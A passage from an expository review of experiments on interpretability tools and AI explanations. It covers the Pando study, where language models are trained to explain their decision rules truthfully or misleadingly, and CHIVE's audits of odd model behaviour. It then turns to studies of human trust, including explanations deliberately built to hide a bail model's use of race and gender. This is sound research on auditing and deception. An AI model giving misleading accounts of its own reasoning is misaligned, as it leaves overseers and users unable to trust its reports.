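Another problem with experiments on tools that read a model's internals is that an investigator who uses the tool to discover the rule a model follows might have learned it just by asking the model. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this by training models to explain themselves truthfully, falsely or not at all.

The researchers trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, to answer yes or no to descriptions with ten labelled fields. The descriptions concerned cars to buy, films to watch or requests that might violate a policy. Each copy learned a randomly generated decision tree that used one to four of the fields. For instance, a copy might say that a request violates policy if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. A truthful copy learned to give those conditions as its reasons,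 while a misleading one learned to cite fields that its rule did not use.

GPT-5.1 then saw ten descriptions with the copy's answers and wrote the rule it thought the copy was following. GPT-4.1 applied that rule to 90 new descriptions. In some conditions GPT-5.1 also saw the copy's explanations of its ten answers, and in others it saw the output of one white-box tool.

**The bound on white-box access.** Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on how much any such tool can add. Let D be the ten examples, V the model's explanation, X a new input, Y the model's answer to it, and W the output of the tool. If Acc* is the accuracy of the best possible predictor with the given information, then

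$$0\le \text{Acc}^*(D,V,W)-\text{Acc}^*(D,V)\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\, I(Y;W\mid D,V,X)}$$

The term I is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much information W provides about Y beyond the examples, the explanation and the input. The lower limit is zero because an ideal predictor can ignore a useless tool. For the upper limit, suppose the predictor gives "yes" a probability η. Its chance of being right is ½ + |η − ½|, so the tool can improve accuracy by no more than the average amount by which it shifts η. Pinsker's inequality limits that shift in terms of I.

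If a truthful explanation already lets the observer work out every answer, I is zero and no tool can help. Otherwise the bound is loose and rarely rules out a useful tool, because an improvement of 5 percentage points requires only 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 units of information, out of a possible 0.69 for a yes-or-no answer. The bound also doesn't show how real predictors will perform, and they can do worse with a tool than without one.

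**Results.** The table shows accuracy on new inputs, averaged over the three topics and four rule sizes. Each figure has a margin of error of about 2 points (90% confidence).

| Information added to the ten examples | Model not trained to explain | Truthful model | Misleading model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanations | 76.4% | **81.8%** | 73.1% |
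| Relevance patching | **79.7%** | 79.4% | **78.7%** |
| Plain gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Adding truthful explanations to the examples helped the predictor most, and adding misleading ones made its predictions slightly worse than with the examples alone. The test may understate the value of truthful explanations because it cut them off after ten tokens (words or parts of words), too few to state most rules with three or four conditions.

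Relevance patching improved predictions whether or not the model's statements were truthful. This feature attribution method passes scores backwards through the network using a modified gradient calculation. Here, it scored each field by its effect on the answer. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing, which maps how internal features influence one another, did not reliably improve predictions over the examples alone.

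To see why, Zhong and colleagues examined what determined the scores that several tools gave to five of the fields in the car task. Whether a field belonged to the planted rule explained an extra 56% of the variation in scores for relevance patching and 19% for plain gradients, but no more than about 2% for the other tools. One of those other tools, the logit lens, translates activations into likely next words, and its scores depended mostly on which field it was scoring. Such a tool can detect that the model represents the car's colour without showing whether the colour affects the model's output.

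Relevance patching beat examples alone by only 4.7 points in accuracy, but by 16.8 points on a 100-point scale in how well the predicted rule named the right fields. To make a prediction, the observer needs to know the thresholds and the order of the tests as well as the fields. With four fields, every method's accuracy fell to about 60%. With three examples instead of ten, relevance patching led by about 10 points when the model's explanations were absent or misleading.

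Some of that advantage reflects how GPT-5.1 used the examples. Zhong and colleagues also wrote a simple program that generates many decision trees, keeps those consistent with the ten examples and takes a majority vote. Without access to the internals, it reached 77.1% for models not trained to explain and 78.5% for misleading ones. The program had the advantage of being designed for rules that are trees, but its results show that the ten examples contained more information than GPT-5.1 extracted.

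An AI research agent also ran 78 experiments over about 25 hours to try to improve on relevance patching, and gained 1 or 2 points. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their models are small and their rules artificial, but expect real audits to be harder, since real behaviour may depend on features that nobody has labelled.

### Behaviours found in real conversations

Researchers know the right answer when they plant a rule, but a tool might work differently on behaviour that nobody planted. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHIVE, a system that finds odd behaviour in ordinary use and determines its causes by experiment. Most of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

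One user had asked about an animation script containing this function:

`function randomNum(max, min) { return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min; }`

The function picks a whole number from 0 to max − 1 and adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma 3 27B, a larger model from Google, gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When CHIVE renamed the parameters from max and min to a and b and changed nothing else, the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30. The names apparently led the model to treat max as the upper limit, although it often did the arithmetic correctly just before answering.

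To reach this result, CHIVE sampled 30 responses to each prompt, and an investigator model, Claude Opus 4.6, flagged behaviour that seemed unexpected. The investigator then edited the prompt in 10 to 15 ways, and another model counted how often the behaviour occurred after each edit. Finally, a judge scored how well the experiments supported the proposed explanation. Each investigation cost about two dollars.

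**Labelling the claims.** The explanation itself may be wrong or incomplete, so Karvonen and colleagues did not use it as the right answer. They used claims that a particular edit changes the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. They discarded results in between, which chance could easily push over the line. The thresholds would sort some of the experiments on randomNum as follows:

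| Edit to the prompt | Rate of the mistake (originally 87%) | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Rename the parameters a and b | 3% | True |
| Add a comment explaining what the parameters do | 73% | False |
| Remove all the surrounding code | 93% | False |
| Ask the model to look for bugs | 43% | Discarded |
| Rename the parameters upper and lower | 57% | Discarded |

The false claims are plausible because the investigator thought each edit was worth trying. Karvonen and colleagues removed claims that named a vague cause, had results that did not repeat, or relied on edits that changed several things at once. That left 1,294 claims about Gemma 3 27B, though the main result was the same for the full set of 4,433.

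**Three tools did not improve predictions.** In the baseline condition, a predictor read the conversation and a claim, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. In the other conditions, it could also make up to five calls to a tool that read the model's activations. The tools were an activation oracle, which answers questions about activations; a natural-language autoencoder, which describes them in words; and a sparse autoencoder. The score in the table is the chance that the predictor rates a random true claim as more likely than a random false one. Guessing would score 0.5.

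| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools improved any predictor's score, and two of them made Gemini's considerably worse. Without the first row to compare against, a score of 0.81 with a tool would have looked like a success. The tools also didn't help with a second model, Qwen3-8B, or after Claude Fable 5 spent a night looking for better prompts and settings for them.

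The predictors did use the output of the explanation tools. In one case, Gemma had called a tool for the streaming site Twitch with the channel name "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The natural-language autoencoder produced phrases about famous streamers, so the predictor concluded that Gemma had chosen xqc, a famous streamer, for his fame and that changing the default would make no difference. Without the autoencoder, the predictor had noticed where the name came from and answered correctly.

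The outputs usually contained references to both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never a statement that one caused the other. An AI judge found explicit causal statements in the natural-language autoencoder's output for 3 of 479 true claims (0.6%). Weaker hints appeared for 47% of true claims but also for 30% of false ones, and they added almost nothing to what the predictor could learn from the conversation. The predictor found no sign of a cause, so it tended to predict that the edit would have no effect. With this autoencoder, Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones.

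The null result from Karvonen and colleagues does not cover methods such as steering, in which researchers alter activations and record what happens. The study gave the predictors read-only access because anyone who can edit the prompt can run the experiment instead of predicting its result, and changing the activations comes close to the same thing.

The best achievable score is also unknown, since some effects may be impossible to predict. If reading the conversation already gets close to that score, no tool could add much. To test this, Karvonen and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B with its reasoning switched on and kept only the claims to which the baseline had given a probability between 25% and 75%. The tools did not help with these claims either. This makes it less likely that a limit on the achievable score is the whole reason the tools don't help, but some of these claims may be unpredictable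 by any method.

Most of the behaviours were also simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in stories. In a post about the paper, Karvonen and colleagues note that in system cards, the safety reports published with new models, developers use these tools on more sophisticated behaviour, which may leave clearer traces in the activations. The same kinds of tool have helped in auditing games, where investigators look for behaviour that researchers trained into a model. Such training can leave concepts in the activations that are not in the prompt, whereas the cause of an ordinary mistake usually is in the prompt.

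Supporters of these tools sometimes argue that the tools are meant to suggest hypotheses for other experiments to test. Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour, and asked two older Claude models to guess the cause from a description of the behaviour. In each case, the right cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. This small set of cases suggests that the harder part of such an investigation is choosing between hypotheses, which the main test measures.

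### Can a model learn to predict itself?

Karvonen and colleagues also used CHIVE's claims as training data. They trained two models, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, to predict whether a given edit would change their own behaviour. Both improved greatly on new claims and performed nearly as well as Opus 4.8, which answered the same questions from the conversation alone.

The training partly carried over to planted cues, which it had not included. In one test, users added their own opinion to a story about a personal conflict and asked who was in the wrong. Before training, Qwen3-8B always predicted that removing the opinion would change its verdict. Afterwards, it predicted a change in 82% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and 9% of those where it hadn't. The larger model still predicted too few changes, identifying only 11% of the cases where the opinion had mattered.

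This ability does not seem to depend on self-knowledge. Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta, predicted Qwen3-8B's behaviour as well as Qwen did when both were trained on the same data about Qwen, and the reverse was also true. Mayne and colleagues found a small advantage for self-explanations, but they compared written explanations from models without special training, so the two results do not directly contradict each other.

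Training the models to write full explanations worked less well. Before training, the explanations helped none of five predictors with CHIVE's claims. After training, they helped the weakest predictors but misled the strongest, because they made confident claims about the effects of specific edits and were often wrong.

### Reconciling the results

Self-explanations therefore helped in Mayne and colleagues' experiment but not in CHIVE's, probably in large part because the tasks differ. A patient's record lists all of its roughly ten features, and the next case differs in one or two, so an explanation that names the important features nearly gives the prediction. In a long conversation, the model's behaviour can depend on a detail that it never mentions. Qwen3-8B was asked to choose two shows from a list of 14 for a story. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and its reasoning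 cited the show's popularity. When CHIVE moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, the model picked it only 4 times.

Mayne and colleagues' results fit this account. The gain shrank as the new case became less similar to the original, and it was only 9.4% and 2.9% for the two models they tested on written questions about social stereotypes. The predictor's strength matters too, since their strongest predictors gained least and the predictors that did not benefit from the tools in CHIVE were stronger still. A person with less skill at reading code or long conversations might gain more than Opus did, but would also have to read thousands of words of tool output, which rarely addresses the question.

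For white-box tools, the findings of Pando and CHIVE are more consistent than their headline results suggest. The methods that helped in Pando measure how strongly each part of the input affects the answer. Those that failed in both experiments describe what the activations contain, but not which of those contents affect the answer. Relevance patching is therefore an obvious method to try on CHIVE's claims, but Karvonen and colleagues tested no attribution method. It might do less well there than in Pando, since an attribution for a single word does not show what would happen if a whole sentence were replaced.

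The experiments also give conflicting evidence about how much a predictor should rely on what a model says about itself. In Pando, explanations added almost 9 points when researchers had made them truthful and subtracted about 2 when researchers had made them false, and GPT-5.1 had no reliable way to distinguish the two. When the explanations were false, it included irrelevant fields from them in its rule noticeably more often than chance would predict. An observer needs to be able to query the model to check an explanation by making the edit it implies and looking at the new answer, as CHIVE did with randomNum.

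## Experiments on trust and reliance

People who work with an AI model usually have to decide whether to act on its output. A loan officer, for example, can accept or overrule a model's recommendation to decline an application. Explanations are supposed to help people make this decision, but someone who can predict a model will not necessarily use it well. In the apartment experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who saw the small model's weights predicted its prices better but did not use its advice any better. To test whether explanations help people decide better, researchers either ask people how much they trust a model or record what they do with its recommendations.

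### Trust, reliance and accuracy

Stated trust is an attitude, which researchers measure by asking people to rate statements such as "I trust this AI" on a scale from 1 to 5. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the model's output. Either can change without the other. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) distinguishes people whose reported beliefs about an AI do not change after feedback, people whose beliefs change too little, and people whose beliefs change but whose reliance does not. A questionnaire alone would not identify the third group.

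The opposite of overreliance is what Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) call underreliance, failing to accept a correct prediction. Two rates describe this behaviour:

$$a=\frac{\text{right outputs followed}}{\text{right outputs}},\qquad o=\frac{\text{wrong outputs followed}}{\text{wrong outputs}}$$

The overreliance rate is o, and the underreliance rate is 1 − a. If there are two options and the model is right in a share p of cases, the person's accuracy is

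$$\text{accuracy}=p\,a+(1-p)(1-o)$$

An explanation that raises a and lowers o always helps, but one that raises both helps only if the model is right often enough. Without explanations, the loan officer in the introduction followed 75% of the right recommendations and 50% of the wrong ones. With explanations, the officer followed 90% of both, and accuracy rose from 70% to 74% because the model was right on 80 of the 100 applications. The table applies the same rates to a harder batch, where the model is right on 60 of 100. All the figures are invented.

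| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Officer's trust rating (1 to 5) | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| Right recommendations followed (of 60) | 45 | 54 |
| Wrong recommendations followed (of 40) | 20 | 36 |
| All recommendations followed (of 100) | 65 | 90 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 65 | 58 |

The officer now trusts the model more and agrees with it far more often, but makes seven fewer correct decisions. Accepting every recommendation would have produced 60 correct decisions. At these rates, the explanations lower the officer's accuracy whenever the model is right less than about 73% of the time.

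The AI's accuracy in an experiment can therefore determine whether persuasive explanations look helpful. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but its clinicians saw only cases where the AI's advice was correct. When all the advice is correct, anything that increases agreement with the AI also increases accuracy, and clinicians cannot overrely on it.

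### Empty and misleading explanations

A well-known experiment in social psychology suggests that people respond to the form of a reason as well as its content. Langer and colleagues asked 120 people at a library photocopier to let someone else go first. When the request was small, 60% agreed if given no reason, 94% if told the person was in a rush, and 93% if the reason was only "because I have to make copies".

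Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tried the same idea with a mock-up of a diet app. Thirty people used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who disliked salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch anyway. Ten people saw no explanations, and ten saw placebos, such as a request for personal details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The other ten read that the app used the details to calculate calorie intake and nutritional values, and saw how certain the system was.

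Two of the ten people without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine who saw placebo explanations and all ten who saw real ones. Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad, while four people in each of the other groups did.

The difference in salad choices is weak evidence, because a gap of four people between groups of ten could easily be due to chance (p is about .09). The placebo text also included a strong claim about the recommended meal, that it would give the best result because the algorithm had calculated it, although this reveals nothing about the algorithm. Salad was also not clearly the wrong choice for someone who wanted to lose weight, so the experiment cannot show whether the extra reliance was appropriate.

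Other experiments have found that a poor explanation can reduce trust or reliance. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people whether Eurovision songs had won or lost. People who were given plausible explanations with little connection to the AI's prediction were less likely to follow the AI. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) used an image-classification task and found that people underestimated a system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. A developer therefore cannot assume that just any explanation will win trust. But trust in Nourani and colleagues' experiment depended on whether the explanation seemed sensible, and a system can be accurate for reasons that people find strange.

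More troublingly, a sensible explanation might hide a model's fault. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) first asked 47 law students which facts a model should use to predict whether a defendant would flee or reoffend on bail. The students most wanted it to use previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court, and to ignore race and gender. The researchers then built a model that did the opposite. It was a short list of if-then rules, so they could show some students the model itself and others only an explanation of it.

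The researchers wrote three explanations, also as if-then rules, each of which matched the model's predictions for at least 97% of defendants. Each of 41 students saw either the model or one explanation and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| Rules the students saw | Mention race and gender | Mention jail and missed court dates | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|---|
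| The model itself | Yes | No | 9.1% |
| First explanation | Yes | Yes | 10% |
| Second explanation | No | No | 70% |
| Third explanation | No | Yes | 88% |

An explanation can match a model this well without mentioning the features it uses, because other features carry the same information. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that this can happen even when the match is perfect. Suppose two features, x₁ and x₂, are always equal in the data, and the model labels a case "risky" when x₂ is at least 0. The explanation "risky when x₁ is at least 0" then matches the model on every case. If x₂ is a feature the law forbids using and x₁ is an acceptable one, the reader will approve a model that breaks the law.

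Only about ten students saw each version, but the gap between 9% and 88% is too large to be due to chance. The experiment shows that someone can deliberately mislead people with explanations, but not how often ordinary methods mislead by accident. Letting people ask questions may help. When six other students could request different explanations, including ones about how the model treated people of different races, only one trusted it.

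### People and AI as a team

Most experiments on reliance concern single recommendations. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) list eight tasks from earlier studies that had reported benefits from explanations, ranging from spotting fake hotel reviews to predicting loan defaults. In every task, the AI would have done better without the person. On one set of hotel reviews, people alone were 51.1% accurate, people with the AI 74.6%, and the AI alone 87.0%. When the AI alone outperforms the team, an explanation can improve the team's results just by persuading people to stop disagreeing with the AI.

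Bansal and colleagues wanted to know whether explanations could help a person and an AI together do better than either alone, so they chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. The AI was 84% accurate on beer and book reviews, which participants labeled as positive or negative, and 65% accurate on questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. They recruited 1,626 online workers and, after screening, had around 100 in each group. On the reviews, participants earned an extra bonus for accuracy above 90%, which they could not reach by copying the AI.

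One group worked alone, and another saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. The other groups also saw explanations. For reviews, LIME highlighted the words that most supported the AI's answer, and some groups also saw the words that supported the other answer. An "adaptive" version showed both sets of words only when the AI's confidence was low. Another version used phrases that one of the researchers had picked.

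On all three tasks, people who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence were more accurate than either people working alone or the AI alone. Adding explanations produced no measurable improvement. On beer reviews, accuracy was 82% for people working alone, 89% for people who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, and 88% for people who also saw LIME's highlights.

Although the averages were similar, explaining the AI's answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right. When it was wrong, the explanations made people less accurate on beer reviews and LSAT questions, but about 5% more accurate on book reviews. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes on book reviews were obvious to most people, who may have learned to rely on the AI less.

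With adaptive explanations, people agreed with the AI less often when its confidence was low, as intended. Their final decisions were no more accurate, perhaps because people can know that an answer is doubtful without knowing the right one. People still liked these explanations. On beer reviews, 70% of those who saw the hand-picked adaptive version found the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence.

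The LSAT part of the study provides little evidence about post-hoc methods. No available program could explain the answers well, so the researchers condensed explanations from a preparation book and wrote a supporting argument for every wrong option. Participants therefore read the best available argument for an answer, whatever the AI's reason for choosing it. Many language-model explanations similarly justify an answer regardless of how the model reached it.

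### Ratings and prediction tests as substitutes

Testing real decisions is expensive, so researchers often measure something easier. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) checked whether two common substitutes, ratings and prediction tests, give the same results as a decision task. Participants saw photographs of meals and a simulated AI's judgments of whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. The AI was right 75% of the time.

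The AI gave one of two kinds of explanation. An explanation by example showed four other meals that the AI had classed as similar. An explanation by ingredients listed the foods it had recognised. Either kind could reveal a mistake. In one case, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and in another, apples and beets for avocado and bacon.

In the prediction test, 183 people saw the explanation and the meal's true fat content, then predicted the AI's decision. In the decision task, another 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 18 had no help from the AI, 19 saw only its recommendations, and 65 saw both kinds of explanation in turn.

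| | Examples | Ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| **Prediction test:** correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| **Prediction test:** trust rating (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| **Decision task:** trust rating (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| **Decision task:** correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| **Decision task:** correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

A developer who ran only the prediction test would have concluded that the explanations were equally good. Asking users in the decision task which they trusted would have led the developer to choose ingredients, although people caught many more of the AI's mistakes with examples. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

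Their explanation is that a prediction test forces people to study the explanation, while someone making a decision can ignore it. When 11 further participants did the decision task while thinking aloud, 8 preferred the examples, like people in the prediction test. Talking may have made them pay more attention.

This is a good reason not to treat prediction scores as a measure of decision quality, but Buçinca and colleagues used a weak prediction test. Participants saw the explanation of the same case they had to predict, which Hase and Bansal avoided because the explanation can give the answer away. A test on new cases might have shown a difference between the two kinds of explanation.

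The experiment is also one of the few in which explanations improved decisions overall. People who saw explanations were right 74% of the time, compared with 68% for people who saw only recommendations (p = .02). The p-value is probably too low. The degrees of freedom show that the test treated about 2,000 answers as independent, but they came from 84 people, only 19 of whom saw no explanations.

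### Clinicians and a biased model

The largest experiment with professionals suggests that explanations help slightly when the AI is sound and do little to protect users when it is not. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. They judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause.

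Each clinician diagnosed two patients without AI and six with it. A standard model made the predictions for three of the six, and a model with a systematic bias made them for the other three. A random half of the clinicians also saw highlighted images as explanations. Without AI, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows the change from this baseline in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

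| | Predictions only | Predictions and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations sometimes showed plainly that something was wrong by highlighting irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Yet they recovered only 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost to the biased predictions (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Explanations may have helped somewhat, but even the top of that interval would leave 4.1 points unrecovered. American regulators had been considering explanations as a safeguard against this kind of error, and the result is a serious objection to relying on them.

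Reviews of medical imaging report similar results, although there is little good evidence. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight studies, or 15.7% of those it covered, as having a low risk of bias. In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with its predictions, and then with saliency maps as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the predictions and to 88.5% with the maps added, but the second increase was not statistically significant. Another of the eight surveyed 97 clinicians, who rated saliency maps highly for clarity and trust, but it did not measure whether the maps improved their diagnoses.

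### When explanations make checking easier

Vasconcelos and colleagues dispute the claim that explanations fail to reduce overreliance. They argue that people weigh the effort of engaging with an explanation against its benefits, and that many earlier explanations did not make the AI's answer any easier to check. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) reports that they ran five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI, and that how much people overrelied on it depended on how difficult the task and the explanation were and how much money was at stake.

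Suppose a loan officer believes that one in ten of an AI model's recommendations is wrong and that a wrong decision costs £200. Checking a recommendation thoroughly then saves £20 on average. If the check takes £30 worth of time, the officer is better off accepting the recommendation without checking it. If an explanation points to the one entry that matters and reduces the cost of checking to £5, the officer should check.

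The same calculation shows how an explanation can increase overreliance. An explanation that sounds convincing but makes checking no easier may mainly persuade the officer that only one recommendation in fifty is wrong. The officer then expects a check to save only £4, so even a £5 check no longer seems worthwhile.

Fok and Weld also emphasise verification, and conclude in the title of a 2024 paper that explanations "rarely enable complementary performance". Their position is compatible with that of Vasconcelos and colleagues. Explanations can help people who use them to verify an answer, but most are poorly suited to this. A loan officer can easily check a statement that the applicant owes £20,000 against the file, but cannot look up a SHAP value of −35 for debt.

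The clinicians' experience shows that people can inspect an explanation without being able to verify the prediction. A doctor who saw that a heat map had marked the wrong part of an X-ray had reason to distrust the prediction, but still could not tell from the heat map whether the patient had pneumonia. In a maze, by contrast, someone can verify the answer by tracing the suggested path to the exit.

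### Visual puzzles and written arguments

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) allows a rough test of this idea because its experiments used explanations in words for both a visual task and a verbal one. The visual task was a set of RAVEN matrices, puzzles in which a person chooses the shape that completes a pattern. The verbal task was a set of LSAT questions. All participants were university students in science and technology who earned money for each correct answer.

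In the first experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing either a written explanation or a heat map. The AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%, but their confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, went from 3.66 to 3.61. The explanation then raised their confidence to 3.81 without improving their accuracy, which was 48.8%.

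The second experiment assigned 100 students to five groups of 20. Each student solved ten puzzles, and the AI was right on six. These puzzles have more than two options, so rejecting a wrong answer is not enough; the student also has to find the right one. Cohen and colleagues call the share of the AI's errors that people correct in this way the recovery rate, r. Someone who follows a share a of the AI's right answers then has an accuracy of

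$$\text{accuracy}=0.6\,a+0.4\,r$$

Students who read explanations by a language model corrected 16.2% of its errors, while those who saw a probability for each option corrected 37.5%. However, the differences in correction rates across the four groups with AI support just missed statistical significance (p = .055). Overall accuracy was also similar in all four groups, at 53.5 to 60.5%, compared with 24.6% for students working alone.

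The two groups also saw answers from different AIs. The explanations came with answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general language model, while the probabilities came with answers from DCNet, a network trained on such puzzles. One system's mistakes may have been easier to spot. According to SmarterArticles, an early version of the paper was titled "The Persuasion Paradox" and claimed that fluent explanations systematically increase confidence and reliance. The August 2026 revision rightly drops that claim.

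The probabilities may be more useful for deciding when to involve a person. Cohen and colleagues calculated how accurate the decisions would have been if the AI's answer had been final whenever its top two probabilities were far apart, and the student had decided the rest. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, higher than any group achieved. They calculated this afterwards from the same students' answers, so the rule still needs to be tested on new people.

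The third experiment gave ten LSAT questions to 80 students in four groups, again with an AI that was right on six. This time ChatGPT-5 supplied the answers, probabilities and written explanations, and the expert explanations came from Bansal and colleagues' experiment.

| Support | Right answers followed | Wrong answers corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
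| With probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| With expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| With language-model explanation | **89.2%** | **47.5%** | **72.5%** |

People shown language-model explanations were 24 points more accurate than those shown only the AI's answer, and they were the only group to do better than the AI's own 60%. By the formula above, 16 of the 24 points came from following more of the AI's right answers and 8 from correcting more of its wrong ones. Since both rates improved, these explanations would have helped whatever the accuracy of the AI.

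The improvement in accuracy is statistically significant (p < .001). The evidence on correcting errors is less certain because Cohen and colleagues report the same test statistic for recovery and accuracy, and at least one is probably a copying mistake. Students still failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors.

The results fit the argument about checking. A student can compare a written argument with the passage it discusses, but to check a written account of a visual pattern, the student has to translate it back into shapes. Cohen and colleagues mention this as one of several possible reasons for the results, because the two tasks also differed in the AI model, the quality of the explanations and how informative the probabilities were. On the LSAT, the model often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer. A cleaner test would use one task and one model and vary only how easy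 the explanation is to check.

### Answers that people cannot check

The argument also implies that explanations should do little to help, and may even harm, people who cannot verify the answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, deliberately created that situation by giving high-school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an entrance exam for India's engineering colleges. Each person saw eight problems with answers from the language model DeepSeek R1, half of which were wrong, and judged whether each answer was correct.

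The experiment had five groups of 25 people. One saw only the model's answers, and another also saw its reasoning trace, the text it had written before answering. A third read a summary of that trace. The other two read explanations that a different model wrote afterwards. For one group it wrote arguments that the answer was correct, and for the other it wrote arguments on both sides. "False trust" is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. In the loan example above, it would be 20 of 65 without explanations (31%) and 36 of 90 with them (40%).

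| Information with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments on both sides | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only arguments on both sides improve people's judgement. Their figures do not support such a sharp contrast. False trust was highest in the group that saw no explanation. People who saw reasoning traces accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones. Only the one-sided argument led people to accept more wrong answers, by about 4 points.

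None of the differences in how often participants accepted wrong answers is reliable. Each rate is based on roughly 100 judgements, which gives a margin of error of about 10 points, and Palod and colleagues report no significance tests. Arguments on both sides are worth testing in a larger trial because they had the best figures for false trust and for rejecting wrong answers.

These results fit poorly with the view that explanations help only when people can check them. Among people who said they could not solve a problem, every kind of explanation was associated with more accurate judgements than no explanation (51 to 59%, compared with 47%). Among those who said they knew the answer, the group without explanations did best, at 80%. The second comparison is probably based on few answers, since the problems were deliberately too hard for most participants. Some people who could not solve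 a problem may also have been able to spot a bad step in an argument.

Participants' ratings were misleading here too. They said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer in 83.0% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the reasoning trace. But the AI had produced the trace while reaching its answer, whereas the argument came from a different model that had played no part in producing that answer.

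Readers who cannot judge an argument might still be able to check a source. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues studied people's reliance on these models' answers to general-knowledge questions. According to Palod and colleagues' summary, explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers, while sources and visible inconsistencies reduced reliance on incorrect ones.

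Timing may also matter. Srinivasan (2025) tested an assistant that gave a supporting explanation when the user's trust was low and a counter-explanation when it was high. This reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38% and improved accuracy by up to 20% among laypeople answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses. Bansal and colleagues' explanations adapted to the AI's confidence instead of the user's trust and did not improve accuracy, so it matters which signal the assistant responds to.

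### Telling people about a model's limits

Developers could also warn people about a model before they use it. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested several introductions to an AI that looks for skin cancer. The 418 participants, a representative sample of British adults, each judged 15 cases. For each case, they saw a skin image, a melanoma score, a score for how reliable the prediction was likely to be, and a saliency map.

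One group saw no examples beforehand, and three others saw confident predictions, unconfident ones or one of each. A fifth group also learned that slightly rotating or blurring an image could greatly change the AI's prediction. Ventura and colleagues measured calibration as the distance between people's ratings and the AI's performance on the cases they saw.

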